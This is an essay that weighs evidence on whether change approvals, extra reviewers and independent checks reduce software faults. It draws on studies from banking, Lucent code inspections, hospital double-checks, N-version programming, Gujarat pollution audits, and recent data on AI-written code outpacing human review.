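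Emergency changes had quicker checks and still failed no more often than other changes. If the full approval process prevented a large share of failures, one might expect emergency changes to fail more often. But an emergency change may be a small repair that senior engineers watch closely. Firms also used the category very differently, and some put almost 20% of their changes in it, probably including fairly routine work. As mentioned in the first section, staff may also have recorded damage from an emergency change under the incident that was already open. If they did so for a third of the incidents that emergency changes caused, the true failure rate for these changes would be 2.25%, well above the rate for all changes.

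The review's best-known finding is that the boards approved over 90% of major changes. Some boards rejected none all year. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* says the review found boards "largely ineffective" as a control, but the approval rate alone cannot support that, because it doesn't show how many rejected changes would have caused incidents. Suppose a board approves 92 of 100 major changes, and 3.8% of those 92, or about 3.5, cause incidents. The board prevented over a third of the failures if two of the eight rejected changes would also have caused incidents, but almost none if the eight were no riskier than the approved changes.

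A board that never rejects a change may still make engineers more careful about what they submit. It might also send a weak proposal back informally and approve an improved version later, in which case the record would show only an approval. To find out whether the boards in the review did either of these things, the FCA would have needed to know what happened to rejected changes and how proposals changed before approval.

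The number of changes is a better reason for doubt. Firms in the review averaged roughly 50 major changes a week. If a single board covered them all in a two-hour weekly meeting, each would get a little over two minutes. That is enough time to notice that two releases clash, but not to examine code. Any real assessment would have to come from people who had studied the change beforehand. Firms at the workshops similarly stressed that subject experts need to review changes from both a technical and a business perspective.

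### Long-standing governance and fewer incidents

The same review also found that firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had a lower proportion of changes that caused incidents. Most firms had introduced their current arrangements between six months and a year earlier. Firms that managed risk continuously as part of daily project work also did better than those that managed it periodically. The FCA concluded that robust governance can help reduce the number and impact of incidents.

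This is evidence that governance in general is more than overhead. People may need a year or more to learn which changes deserve attention and whom to ask, and a board that has seen many failures may ask better questions. A company that abolished its governance arrangements because of DORA's findings could lose that experience.

But older rules are not necessarily stricter. Cause could also run the other way. Firms told the FCA that they reviewed their arrangements after lessons-learned exercises as well as periodically, so a firm that had a bad outage would be more likely to have new rules. If the benefit does come from stability, that is a reason not to add another approval step after every incident, since each addition makes the arrangements newer.

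The main sample had only 23 firms, so any of these patterns could depend on a few unusual companies. Firms that described more of their development as DevOps had a slightly higher change failure rate, which does not fit DORA's account. The FCA drew no firm conclusion from this result because the sample was so small, and similar caution applies to the governance finding.

### Do smaller, more frequent releases fail less?

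Companies that release often generally have fewer failures per release, as we would expect if approvals do harm by making releases larger and rarer, as the previous section described. In DORA's *2016 State of DevOps Report*, high performers deployed 200 times more often than low performers and had a change failure rate three times lower. The FCA likewise found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had a higher rate of successful changes.

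DORA's researchers grouped respondents by both speed and stability, so the differences in both between the top and bottom groups are partly a result of the grouping. The FCA's frequent releasers also had other advantages. Among the firms that deployed at least weekly, 78% used a mostly or fully automated process and 89% used microservices, small components that a team can release separately. They also tended to have less outdated technology. A firm that released more often without these investments might not get the same results.

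That may have happened to some respondents to Puppet and DORA's *2017 State of DevOps Report* (2017). Low performers reported more frequent deployments and shorter lead times than low performers had the year before, but also higher failure rates and slower recovery. The researchers suspected that pressure to deploy faster had led these teams to neglect quality. In DORA's *State of DevOps 2015* (2015), by contrast, high performers were no faster than the previous year's but significantly more stable. Each year's groups contain different respondents, so neither comparison follows the same teams over time.

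A company with a lower failure rate can still have more failures if it deploys more often. In the 2019 survey, elite performers deployed 208 times as often as low performers, and their changes were one-seventh as likely to fail. Taken at face value, that means about 30 times as many failures. But they also recovered 2,604 times faster, so their systems would have spent roughly a ninetieth as much time in a failed state. These multiples come from rough survey answers and compare the two extremes, but quick recovery may still account for much of the benefit of frequent releases. A company whose failures do permanent damage, such as sending money to the wrong accounts, would benefit less.

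### Comparing a company with itself

Studying the same company before and after it adds or removes an approval step would avoid many of these problems, because its size, industry and older systems would stay much the same. The surveys and the FCA review do not do this. The closest they come is a remark by DORA's researchers that organisations they worked with had achieved "exponential improvements" in speed, stability and availability within months. But those organisations were improving their technical practices and their approval policies together, so the effect of removing a board cannot be separated from the rest.

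A company could collect the basic data itself. DORA's guidance suggests tracking the proportion of changes that need external approval and how long they wait for it. The company would also have to count incidents the same way throughout and avoid introducing new tests at the same time. Starting just after a bad outage would be a mistake, because failures often fall back towards their usual level after an exceptionally bad period, and people would credit a new approval step for the drop.

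If 3.8% of major changes normally cause incidents, the company would also need about 1,200 major changes before the new policy and 1,200 after it for a standard statistical test to have a good chance of detecting a halving of that rate. Detecting a drop of one-fifth would take about 9,000 in each period, which is more than three years' worth at an average firm in the FCA review. So a single company could learn fairly quickly whether a new sign-off had a large effect, but it would probably have to pool its data with other firms to detect a modest one.

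## Do more reviewers find more faults?

A second reviewer probably finds some faults that the first one missed, but in the best experiment on the question, four reviewers found no more faults than two reviewers did. Unlike the surveys of companies, the experiment varied the number of reviewers at random within one project, so a company's size or the age of its systems cannot explain the result. It took place in the 1990s, so the results may not fully apply to code that AI agents write.

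### One, two or four reviewers at Lucent

*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) studied a live project at Lucent Technologies, a maker of telephone equipment. A team there was writing a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run, for the developers of a telephone switch. The compiler came to more than 55,000 new lines of code. Over 18 months, the researchers followed 88 inspections, a formal kind of code review in which people first read the code alone and then discuss it at a meeting. Most of the reviewers came from a pool of 11 developers who had each been at the organisation for at least five years.

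Each time an author finished a piece of code, usually about 300 lines, a researcher randomly chose the reviewers, the number of reviewers on a team (one, two or four) and the number of teams (one or two). If there were two teams, he also chose at random whether the author had to fix the faults the first team found before the second team met. The researchers left out two teams of four because of the cost.

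The study counted only real faults, such as code that broke a requirement. These made up 18% of the issues that teams recorded at meetings. Another 60% concerned readability or coding style, and 22% needed no change. Judging these reviews by the number of comments would mostly have measured opinions about readability and style.

| Arrangement | Inspections | Real faults found | Median wait for the meeting |
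|---|---|---|---|
| One team of one | 7 | fewer than one team of two | about 10 working days |
| One team of two | 26 | more than one team of one | about 10 |
| One team of four | 13 | no more than one team of two | about 10 |
| Two teams of one, no repair between | 18 | no more than one team of two | about 10 |
| Two teams of one, repair between | 5 | no more than without the repair | about 10 |
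| Two teams of two, no repair between | 15 | no more than one team of four | about 10 |
| Two teams of two, repair between | 4 | no clear gain over the same teams without repair | 20 |

Larger teams needed more labour but did not have to wait longer. The long delay appeared only when a second pair of reviewers had to wait for the author to finish repairs. *What Makes Inspections Work?*, by Porter and Votta, two of the researchers, traces it to the time needed to schedule the second inspection. There were only four such inspections, because the project stopped using the arrangement early. But many organisations add approvals this way, with each new approver waiting for the one before. Having two people read a change during the same week may cause much less delay than having them read it in turn.

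### Why four reviewers did no better than two

Porter and colleagues looked for an explanation in the reviewers' notes. Reading alone, each member of a four-person team found about as many faults as each member of a two-person team, and teammates rarely reported the same fault. Four reviewers should therefore have come to the meeting with about twice as many faults as two. But in their meetings, the larger teams found no more new faults than the smaller teams and dismissed a larger share of the reported problems. Porter and colleagues suggest that some of the dismissed problems may have been real faults.

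This is only a partial explanation. About 30% of faults in the experiment first came up at a meeting. If four reviewers brought twice as many faults from their reading, and the meeting added the same number as before, the total should have risen by about 70%. Mistaken dismissals would have had to cancel nearly all of that increase. It is also possible that four reviewers found somewhat more faults but 13 inspections were too few to show it, because the number of faults varied widely between pieces of code.

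The notes are also a small test of diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave work to others that Sagan warned about among nuclear guards. At Lucent, reviewers on larger teams read no less effectively than those on smaller teams. But each reviewer listed their findings on a personal form, and a researcher attended 125 of the 130 meetings, so a reviewer who had done nothing would have been easy to notice. An approver who only has to click a button can rely on colleagues without anyone knowing.

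Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) analysed the same data again in *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* to find what did explain the number of faults found. The size of the code, its part of the compiler and the presence of two particular reviewers accounted for about half of the variation. Team size had no significant effect once they allowed for these factors. According to Porter and Votta, the number of reviewers, the number of teams and the repairs made between the teams' reviews together explained only 3% of the variation. A manager at Lucent would probably have gained more from choosing the right reviewer than from adding another.

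The second analysis also weakens the evidence that two reviewers are better than one. That finding depends on only seven inspections by lone reviewers, and one of the two influential reviewers did none of them. But the project stopped using lone reviewers in early 1995, and code from its first months yielded far more faults per line than later code, so the lone reviewers probably had more faults to find than the average team. They still found fewer. A second reviewer therefore probably helps, but how much is very uncertain.

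### Does well-reviewed code fail less after release?

The Lucent experiment counted only the faults that reviewers found. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) studied the faults that escaped review in three open-source systems: the application toolkit Qt and the imaging packages VTK and ITK. They counted the faults that developers fixed in each component (a folder of code) during the six months after each release, then checked whether components with less review had more of these faults.

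The results for coverage, the share of changes that someone had reviewed, were mixed. In Qt 5.0, 18% of the fully reviewed components had at least one fault after release, compared with 23% of the others. In Qt 5.1 the figures were 11% and 35%. Only the second difference was statistically significant. But when McIntosh and colleagues controlled for other features of the components, such as their size, earlier faults and the number of occasional contributors, coverage was significant in Qt 5.0 and not in 5.1. It was also significant in VTK but not in ITK.

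Some of the least reviewed code, in nine Qt components that handle serial ports, had many faults. Reviewers had checked no more than a tenth of the changes to each component. Much of that code came from an experimental area of the project with looser rules, so it may also have been less mature.

McIntosh and colleagues then looked only at the fully reviewed components and examined how seriously people had reviewed them. Components with more changes that nobody had discussed tended to have more faults in all three releases they could study. Two other signs of weak review, approval by the change's author alone and reading faster than 200 lines an hour, were each significantly associated with faults in only one release. The researchers estimate that a Qt component has up to five additional faults when authors alone approve at least 84% of its changes. This is an extreme case, and the calculation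 rounds every prediction up to the next whole fault.

The findings did not hold up well when other researchers repeated the analysis. *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015) had extended the work to include reviewers' expertise, and again reported a significant link with quality. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) applied the same methods to the Qt data, obtained from McIntosh, and then to Google's Chrome browser. Its statistical model explained the number of later faults almost as well without any measures of review. Hasty review was among the strongest predictors in one Qt release, but dropped out of the original analysis of the release before it. Discussion length mattered in Qt but not in Chrome.

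Size, earlier faults and the number of authors predicted later faults better than any measure of review, although how well they did so varied between projects. Krutauz and colleagues also mapped how all the measures relate to one another and found no direct link between review and later faults. Changes without discussion tended to occur in files that had already had many faults, and those files went on to have more. McIntosh told Krutauz and colleagues that he had not expected measures of review to matter more than the traditional ones.

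This doesn't mean review is useless. Chrome requires a review of every change, so its data contain almost no unreviewed code for comparison. Developers may also give more attention to code they already consider risky, which would hide a benefit. In the Krutauz analysis, components with more earlier faults tended to have more reviewers. Approval without discussion is still a modest warning sign that code may deserve a closer look. Neither study shows that adding reviewers to a change would reduce its faults.

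### Second checks that repeat the first

Hospitals have more direct evidence on the effects of requiring a second person. Many require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020) is an observational study of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in hospital. It distinguishes an independent check, in which the second nurse works from the original order, from a primed one, in which the first nurse's words or actions influence the second. A nurse who has heard a colleague read out the dose is likely to see the number she expects when she looks at the syringe.

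*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review that draws on the study, reports that nurses did more than 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent, as the rule intended them to be. The study's abstract, reproduced in IVTeam's *Double checking and medication administration errors full text*, reports that primed checks did not reduce errors or their severity compared with a check by one nurse. Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

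The study cannot show how well independent checks work, because at most about 50 checks (1% of up to 5,140) were independent. Patient Safety Learning's *Associations between double checking and medication administration errors* (2020) also notes that errors were rarer and less serious when nurses double-checked a dose that didn't require it. Choosing to check may have made them more careful, but nurses who volunteer for an extra check may also be more careful in general, or may do it when the ward is quiet.

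Other hospital studies leave the question open. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found only 13 studies. Their quality was uneven, and ten were observational. In *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, however, double-checking was associated with a 30% lower risk that a patient missed a dose. A missed dose may be easier for a second nurse to notice than a wrong one, because it can leave a gap in the record. The same article cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence of a benefit, and notes that most comparisons had not established whether the second check was independent.

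A required second approval of a software change can easily become a primed check, because the second reviewer usually sees the first one's comments and approval. Hiding both until the second reviewer has finished would remove the most obvious source of priming and take almost no effort. But code review differs from giving medicines in many ways, so a team should measure whether this helps.

### How to measure what a reviewer catches

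The most direct method is fault seeding, which means planting known faults in trial changes. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted faults, their estimated catch rate is 60%. If they also find 30 real faults in the same code, it probably contained about 50 real faults (30 / 0.6), of which about 20 remain. These estimates are rough, because with only 20 planted faults the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

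The planted faults have to resemble the real ones. The invented company from earlier has 50 faults a year, half of them visible slips and half timing errors, and its reviewer finds 30. If the company planted only visible slips, she would catch 90% of them, and the company would estimate that its code had contained 33 faults and that about three remained, when 20 did. The team should also include some changes without faults in the trial, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted fault.

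An average catch rate doesn't show which errors people miss most often. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted errors, the typical participant caught or avoided six of eight errors and hazards. While 95% drew up the correct volume, only 55% noticed that the drug was wrong, and only 60% noticed a mismatch in the patient's name. The typical participant also carried out just one of the seven steps of the double-check, which a record showing only that the check took place would not show.

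Another method, capture and recapture, needs no planted faults. Biologists use it to estimate the number of animals in an area by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. For code, two reviewers read the same change separately and compare their lists:

estimated number of faults = (faults the first found) × (faults the second found) / (faults both found)

The overlap between two reviewers' findings gives an estimate of how many faults both missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 faults and the second finds 10, including 6 of those 12. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's faults, so we estimate that she found half of all faults, which makes the total 20. Together they found 16, so about 4 remain.

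This method underestimates how many faults remain when both reviewers find the same faults easy to spot. In the invented company, two similar reviewers would each find 30 faults, with 22.5 in common on average. Together they would find 37.5. The formula estimates a total of 40, so only 2.5 seem to remain, when the true number remaining is 12.5. Estimating visible slips and timing errors separately would remove the problem in this example, because all the faults within each kind are equally hard to find.

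When two checks have opposite strengths, the method overestimates how many faults remain. The company's reviewer and its very different test would have only 13.5 faults in common, so the formula would give an estimate of about 20 remaining faults when there were only 3.5. Without planted faults or later failures to compare with, a team can't easily tell whether its estimate is too high or too low.

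Porter and colleagues tried capture-recapture at Lucent but gave it up because reviewers often found completely different faults, which makes the formula divide by zero. The lack of overlap may often have been due to chance rather than differences in the reviewers' strengths. At the typical rate of 12 faults per thousand lines, a 300-line piece of code yielded only three or four faults, and some of those came up at the meeting, so the reviewers' own lists were short. A team should therefore combine the lists from many changes before making an estimate.

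Even without estimating the total number of faults, the team can use the separate lists to count the real faults that only the second reviewer found. To test whether having a second reviewer also makes the first less careful, the team could randomly assign each change one or two reviewers and compare the first reviewer's results in the two groups.

### When a second reviewer is worth having

No study described here randomly assigned changes to be reviewed or not, so the full benefit of a first reviewer is unknown. The Lucent figures suggest that careful reading finds faults in little time. The typical inspection took 22 person-hours and found 12 real faults per thousand lines, which is a little under two person-hours per fault. Testing would have caught some of those faults later, but most organisations would probably still think it worth two hours to remove a fault from a telephone switch.

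A second reviewer is more likely to be worth the time when the first misses many faults. Porter and colleagues tentatively concluded, from a small number of inspections, that a second team helps only when there are more faults than one team can find. A short, well-tested change may have few faults left after the first review. The gain also depends on whether the second reviewer reads the change before seeing the first one's opinion, and on whether she is good at finding the kinds of fault the change is likely to contain.

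Asking for second checks less often may also help. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of Italian hospital units for newborns, found that double-checking only high-risk drugs during preparation was more effective at detecting errors than double-checking every drug. The units may have differed in other ways, including how well they recorded errors. But the result fits the advice of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, which recommends selective double-checks so that the checks don't turn into a ritual. A software team could similarly reserve second reviews for changes to payments, access rights or stored data.

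The evidence for a third and fourth reviewer is weaker still, and the time may be better spent improving how the existing reviewers read. Porter and Votta describe an experiment in which 23 teams of three looked for faults in software requirements. In some teams, each member followed a set procedure for finding a different class of fault. These teams found a larger share of the faults than teams that used a general checklist or no set method. Their members caught more of the faults their own procedure targeted and no fewer of the others. Reviewers with a general checklist did no better than those with no set method, so adding a checklist to an approval form may not help much either.

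## What changes when a check is made independent?

A check can differ from the author's own in who does it, their incentives, their method and the information they start from. Most approval rules require only a different person. Experiments suggest that a different person helps, but much less than if people made unrelated mistakes. Changing the checkers' incentives can make a large difference if they have been reporting falsely.

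### One check, four kinds of independence

Suppose the theatre from the first section decides to charge its booking fee once per order. An engineer writes the code, and a teammate reviews it before release. She may catch a mistake he has stopped seeing. But they both answer to a manager who wants the change live before the Christmas sale, and she checks the code against the engineer's summary of what it should do. If the theatre's contract with a touring company requires a fee for every ticket, she will approve the wrong fee because neither of them has read the contract.

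Each check in this table differs from the author's first reading in only one way:

| What differs | Example | Fault it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The teammate reads the code against the author's summary | A wrong variable name |
| Incentives | The author reads the code again after the manager postpones the launch and offers a bonus for faults | A problem he had hoped nobody would raise |
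| Method | The author sends the page thousands of simulated orders at once | Two payments that collide |
| Information | The author reads the code again with the touring company's contract beside him | A fee per order where the contract requires one per ticket |

Engineers who build critical systems divide independence differently. *Verification and Validation Without Independence* (Arthur and Nance, 2000) quotes the IEEE standard for software verification, which defines three types. Technical independence means that the checkers did not develop the software and form their own understanding of the problem, so it covers both people and information. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation decides what to examine and how, and can report without pressure from the developers. Financial independence puts the checking budget outside the developers' control, so they can't cut it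 when the project runs late. Managerial and financial independence mainly protect the checkers' incentives. The standard lets checkers choose their method but doesn't require it to differ from the developers' method.

A check can be independent in some ways but not others. Zelkowitz and Rus (2004) describe how one company wrote the Space Shuttle's software and another checked it, with both reporting to NASA at the same level. But the checkers worked in the same place as the developers and talked to them informally. That probably helped the checkers understand the software, but they may also have picked up some of the developers' assumptions.

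### Separate programmers who make the same mistakes

The clearest evidence on what different people add comes from N-version programming, which Eckhardt and Lee studied. In this method, separately written programs vote and the majority answer is used. The idea came from hardware, where duplicate parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that software doesn't automatically get the same benefit, because its failures come from design faults.

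Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not filter out the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

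Each program was very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs. One of the California programs failed on all 323 inputs where one of the Virginia programs failed. If those two had failed independently, they would most likely never have failed together.

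Some programmers made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. Comparing cosines works in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. At least two programmers forgot one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. The specification was clear on both points, so Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and numerical methods. When they asked the students which parts were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's theory that some inputs are hard for everyone. Programs could also fail together because of different faults, and *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examines this puzzle.

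Separate versions still helped. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, while a majority vote among three failed on about 40. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on about one. So an engineer who assumed independence would have been right to add versions but would have underestimated the remaining risk by a factor of about 40.

The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson had used a casual process, "classroom programmers" and too few tests. Avizienis believed that stricter development rules would have removed most of the faults before the programs entered the experiment. In his group's experiment with six versions, the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

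In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argued that counting identical faults doesn't show how often programs fail together, and said they could find no sign that the UCLA group had tested for independence. They also pointed out that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. Their best evidence was a NASA experiment with 20 program versions from four universities, which also found that failures were not independent. It used a development method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics took part in it.

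Two experiments with different processes had the same result, which settles the narrow question fairly well. Avizienis could still be right that a stricter process would make joint failures rarer. Knight and Leveson noted that nobody had compared two processes on the same program. Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the correlation of faults a debatable topic in their 2005 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. Experiments may never settle it for extremely reliable software. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence when failures are that rare.

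The programs were also short (327 to 1,004 lines), and the experiment compared their authors with each other and included no reviewers. But a reviewer checking whether three points lie on a line can forget the same case as the author. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), cheap code from language models has led people to experiment again with writing multiple versions of a program, though models can share errors too.

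### When the plant pays its own auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must have an outside auditor measure their emissions, but until researchers intervened, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. On paper, auditors also had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

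*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards had largely failed. For particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 7% of plants over the legal limit. When technical staff from engineering colleges measured the same chimneys without warning, 59% of readings were over it. Auditors reported 73% of plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that range. Many auditors had probably measured nothing. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant.

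Working with the state regulator, the researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a reformed system for two years. It changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so plants could no longer shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work whatever the report said.
- Staff from the engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew that this could happen but not where.
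- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reforms reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some continued, since 39% of the particulate readings that auditors reported at reformed plants were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

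Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. These firms reported more violations at plants under the reformed system than at the others, so differences in skill or equipment between firms can't explain the result. The firms already knew how to measure pollution and reported it more truthfully when their income no longer depended on pleasing the plant.

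The reformed plants also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the difference came from cleaner waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The reductions were greatest at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, so the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Part of the average difference also came from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had evidence that those readings were genuine.

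The experiment can't show how much each reform contributed, because every reformed plant received the whole package. Auditors began reporting much more pollution just as they started being paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They also argue that the reforms depend on each other. For example, if repeat measurements were the only reform, plants could still choose their auditors, and auditors would still have a reason to build a reputation for leniency.

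### More inspections of the same kind

The group also tested the effect of more frequent inspections by the regulator. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) gives preliminary results for a random half of a larger sample of plants. Recently retired staff of the regulator carried out extra inspections, which raised the average from about two a year to four. The regulator cited the plants that got extra inspections for more violations and threatened more of them with closure. Their pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

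Duflo and colleagues suggest that the extra inspections had little effect because several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty. An extra approval step would have the same weakness if the approver could record objections but not stop a release.

This doesn't prove that better audits work while more inspections don't. The difference between falls of 0.21 and 0.1 may be due to chance, and government inspectors differ from private auditors in other ways. Extra checks have worked elsewhere. In California, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) found fewer injuries at workplaces that received random safety inspections. The plants in Gujarat already had about two inspections a year, and a third or fourth may add less than a first. Workplace hazards may also be easier to fix than industrial pollution.

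### Independent verification of software

In software, the fullest form of independent checking is independent verification and validation. An organisation separate from the developers checks each stage of the work against its requirements, and checks that the finished system does what its users need. *Evaluating the effectiveness of independent verification and validation* (Arthur, Gröner and colleagues, 1999) reports a NASA-funded study of whether this helps. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998), apparently an earlier report on the same study, describes the design. Two groups built software from the same requirements, but only one had an independent checking team. The researchers recorded when each group found faults and how long repairs took.

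Arthur and Nance report that the group with independent checkers found errors a full development phase earlier, needed half the effort to remove them, and produced a more robust system. But there was only one group on each side, so the difference could come from one group being better at its job. A statistical test on hundreds of faults would not solve this, because all the faults in each group came from the same people. Both groups did some verification, but the independent team probably also added labour, so the study can't separate the benefit of independence from the benefit of more checking.

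*A practical experience with independent verification and validation* reports a contrasting result from another NASA laboratory, which used the method on two medium-sized flight dynamics projects and compared them with two similar earlier ones. Independent verification neither helped the process nor improved the product. Four projects are too few to settle the matter, and earlier projects are an imperfect comparison, but the result is a reason not to assume that a separate team is always worthwhile.

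Arthur and Nance cite an estimate that independent verification adds 10–18% to development costs. They also cite a study in which it recovered 92–180% of its cost when it began with the requirements, but only 20–28% when it began with the coding. Arthur led the 1999 study and strongly favours the practice, so these figures would be more convincing from a less committed source. Still, it is plausible that an early start recovers more, because checkers who start with the requirements can work out for themselves what the system should do and correct a misunderstanding before anyone builds on it.

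### What carries over from factories to software

The Gujarat reforms dealt with misreporting, but many software reviewers fail to see the fault at all. An auditor who invents a reading can take a real one once it is in his interest. A reviewer who misses a timing error may have read the code as carefully as she could. A bonus for accuracy might make her less likely to skim, but it would not make the error visible in the code. She would need a different method, such as a test under heavy load.

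Some approvers do resemble the auditors. A board that gets two minutes for each major change, as in the earlier estimate for British financial firms, is like an auditor paid less than it costs to take a sample. Authors who choose their own reviewers can also favour colleagues who approve quickly, and an AI developer that selects its own outside auditor may create a similar conflict. In these cases, a company could adapt the Gujarat reforms by choosing reviewers at random from those with the right skills, giving them enough time, and ensuring that their bonuses don't depend on the launch date.

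A company could also re-examine a random fifth of its approved changes. This would cost the hypothetical company with 1,000 changes a year $30,000 at the earlier price of $150 per check, compared with $150,000 for a second review of every change. The repeat checks would directly catch fewer faults than a second reviewer would, but reviewers would know that someone might later examine any change they had approved.

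Repeat checks are harder to interpret in software than in a factory, because similar reviewers miss many of the same faults. If a second reviewer at the invented company repeated all of the first reviewer's work, he would find on average only 7.5 of the 20 faults she missed. She would then seem to have missed 7.5 of 37.5 known faults, or 20%, when her true miss rate is 40%. The very different test would find 16.5 of the 20, giving an estimated miss rate of 35%.

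If a company paid reviewers for agreeing with a similar colleague, it would reward them for sharing that colleague's blind spots. It would do better to use a different method for the repeat checks, or to plant faults in some changes.

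## What happens to review when AI writes the change?

AI helps developers write changes faster than their colleagues can read them. At the company with the most detailed published records, people now review a smaller share of changes and comment on fewer of those they review. Reverts have not become more common there, but they are a weak measure of faults. Having someone carefully read a change that nobody has read may help a lot, but another sign-off from the same overstretched reviewers probably adds little.

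### More code for each reviewer

At Meta, changes merged by people contained 105.9% more lines of code than a year earlier, and each developer made 51% more changes a month. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) attributes over 80% of the rise in the number of changes to AI agents. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer now produces about three times as much code for others to read (2.06 × 1.51 = 3.1). The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting. These figures come from Meta employees making the case for the company's automated approval system, but the delays are plausible given how much the code grew.

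*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time AI was writing about 90% of new pull requests.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
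|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose 2.09 times, and the company also had more developers by the end, so total pull requests rose 3.1 times. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times, which doubled the load on each reviewer.

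The percentages understate the growth in unreviewed changes because the total number of pull requests also rose. For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it now had about 310. Reviewers commented on roughly 65 of these, compared with 39 before, so people were doing more reviewing. But the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer can approve a change without comment after reading it carefully and finding nothing wrong, but this is less likely when they have twice as many changes to read and each is nearly twice as long.

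The company paid for AI tools without limits and had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest. He et al. therefore treat the rise in output as an upper bound for the industry. A smaller rise would put less strain on reviewers.

### Do people review AI-written changes less?

Studies of open-source projects reach different conclusions about how AI-written changes are reviewed, partly because they count reviews differently. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated and human-written pull requests in the same GitHub repositories. Most of the AI-generated pull requests received no review. AI agents did most of the reviewing on the rest, and people often took part by giving the agent further instructions rather than assessing the code themselves.

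The difference looks smaller in the open repositories of AI developers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and counts a pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author formally reviewed it. About 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use were reviewed throughout the period. The rate for those with signs of AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removes this gap, which suggests that a few very active people account for much of it. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

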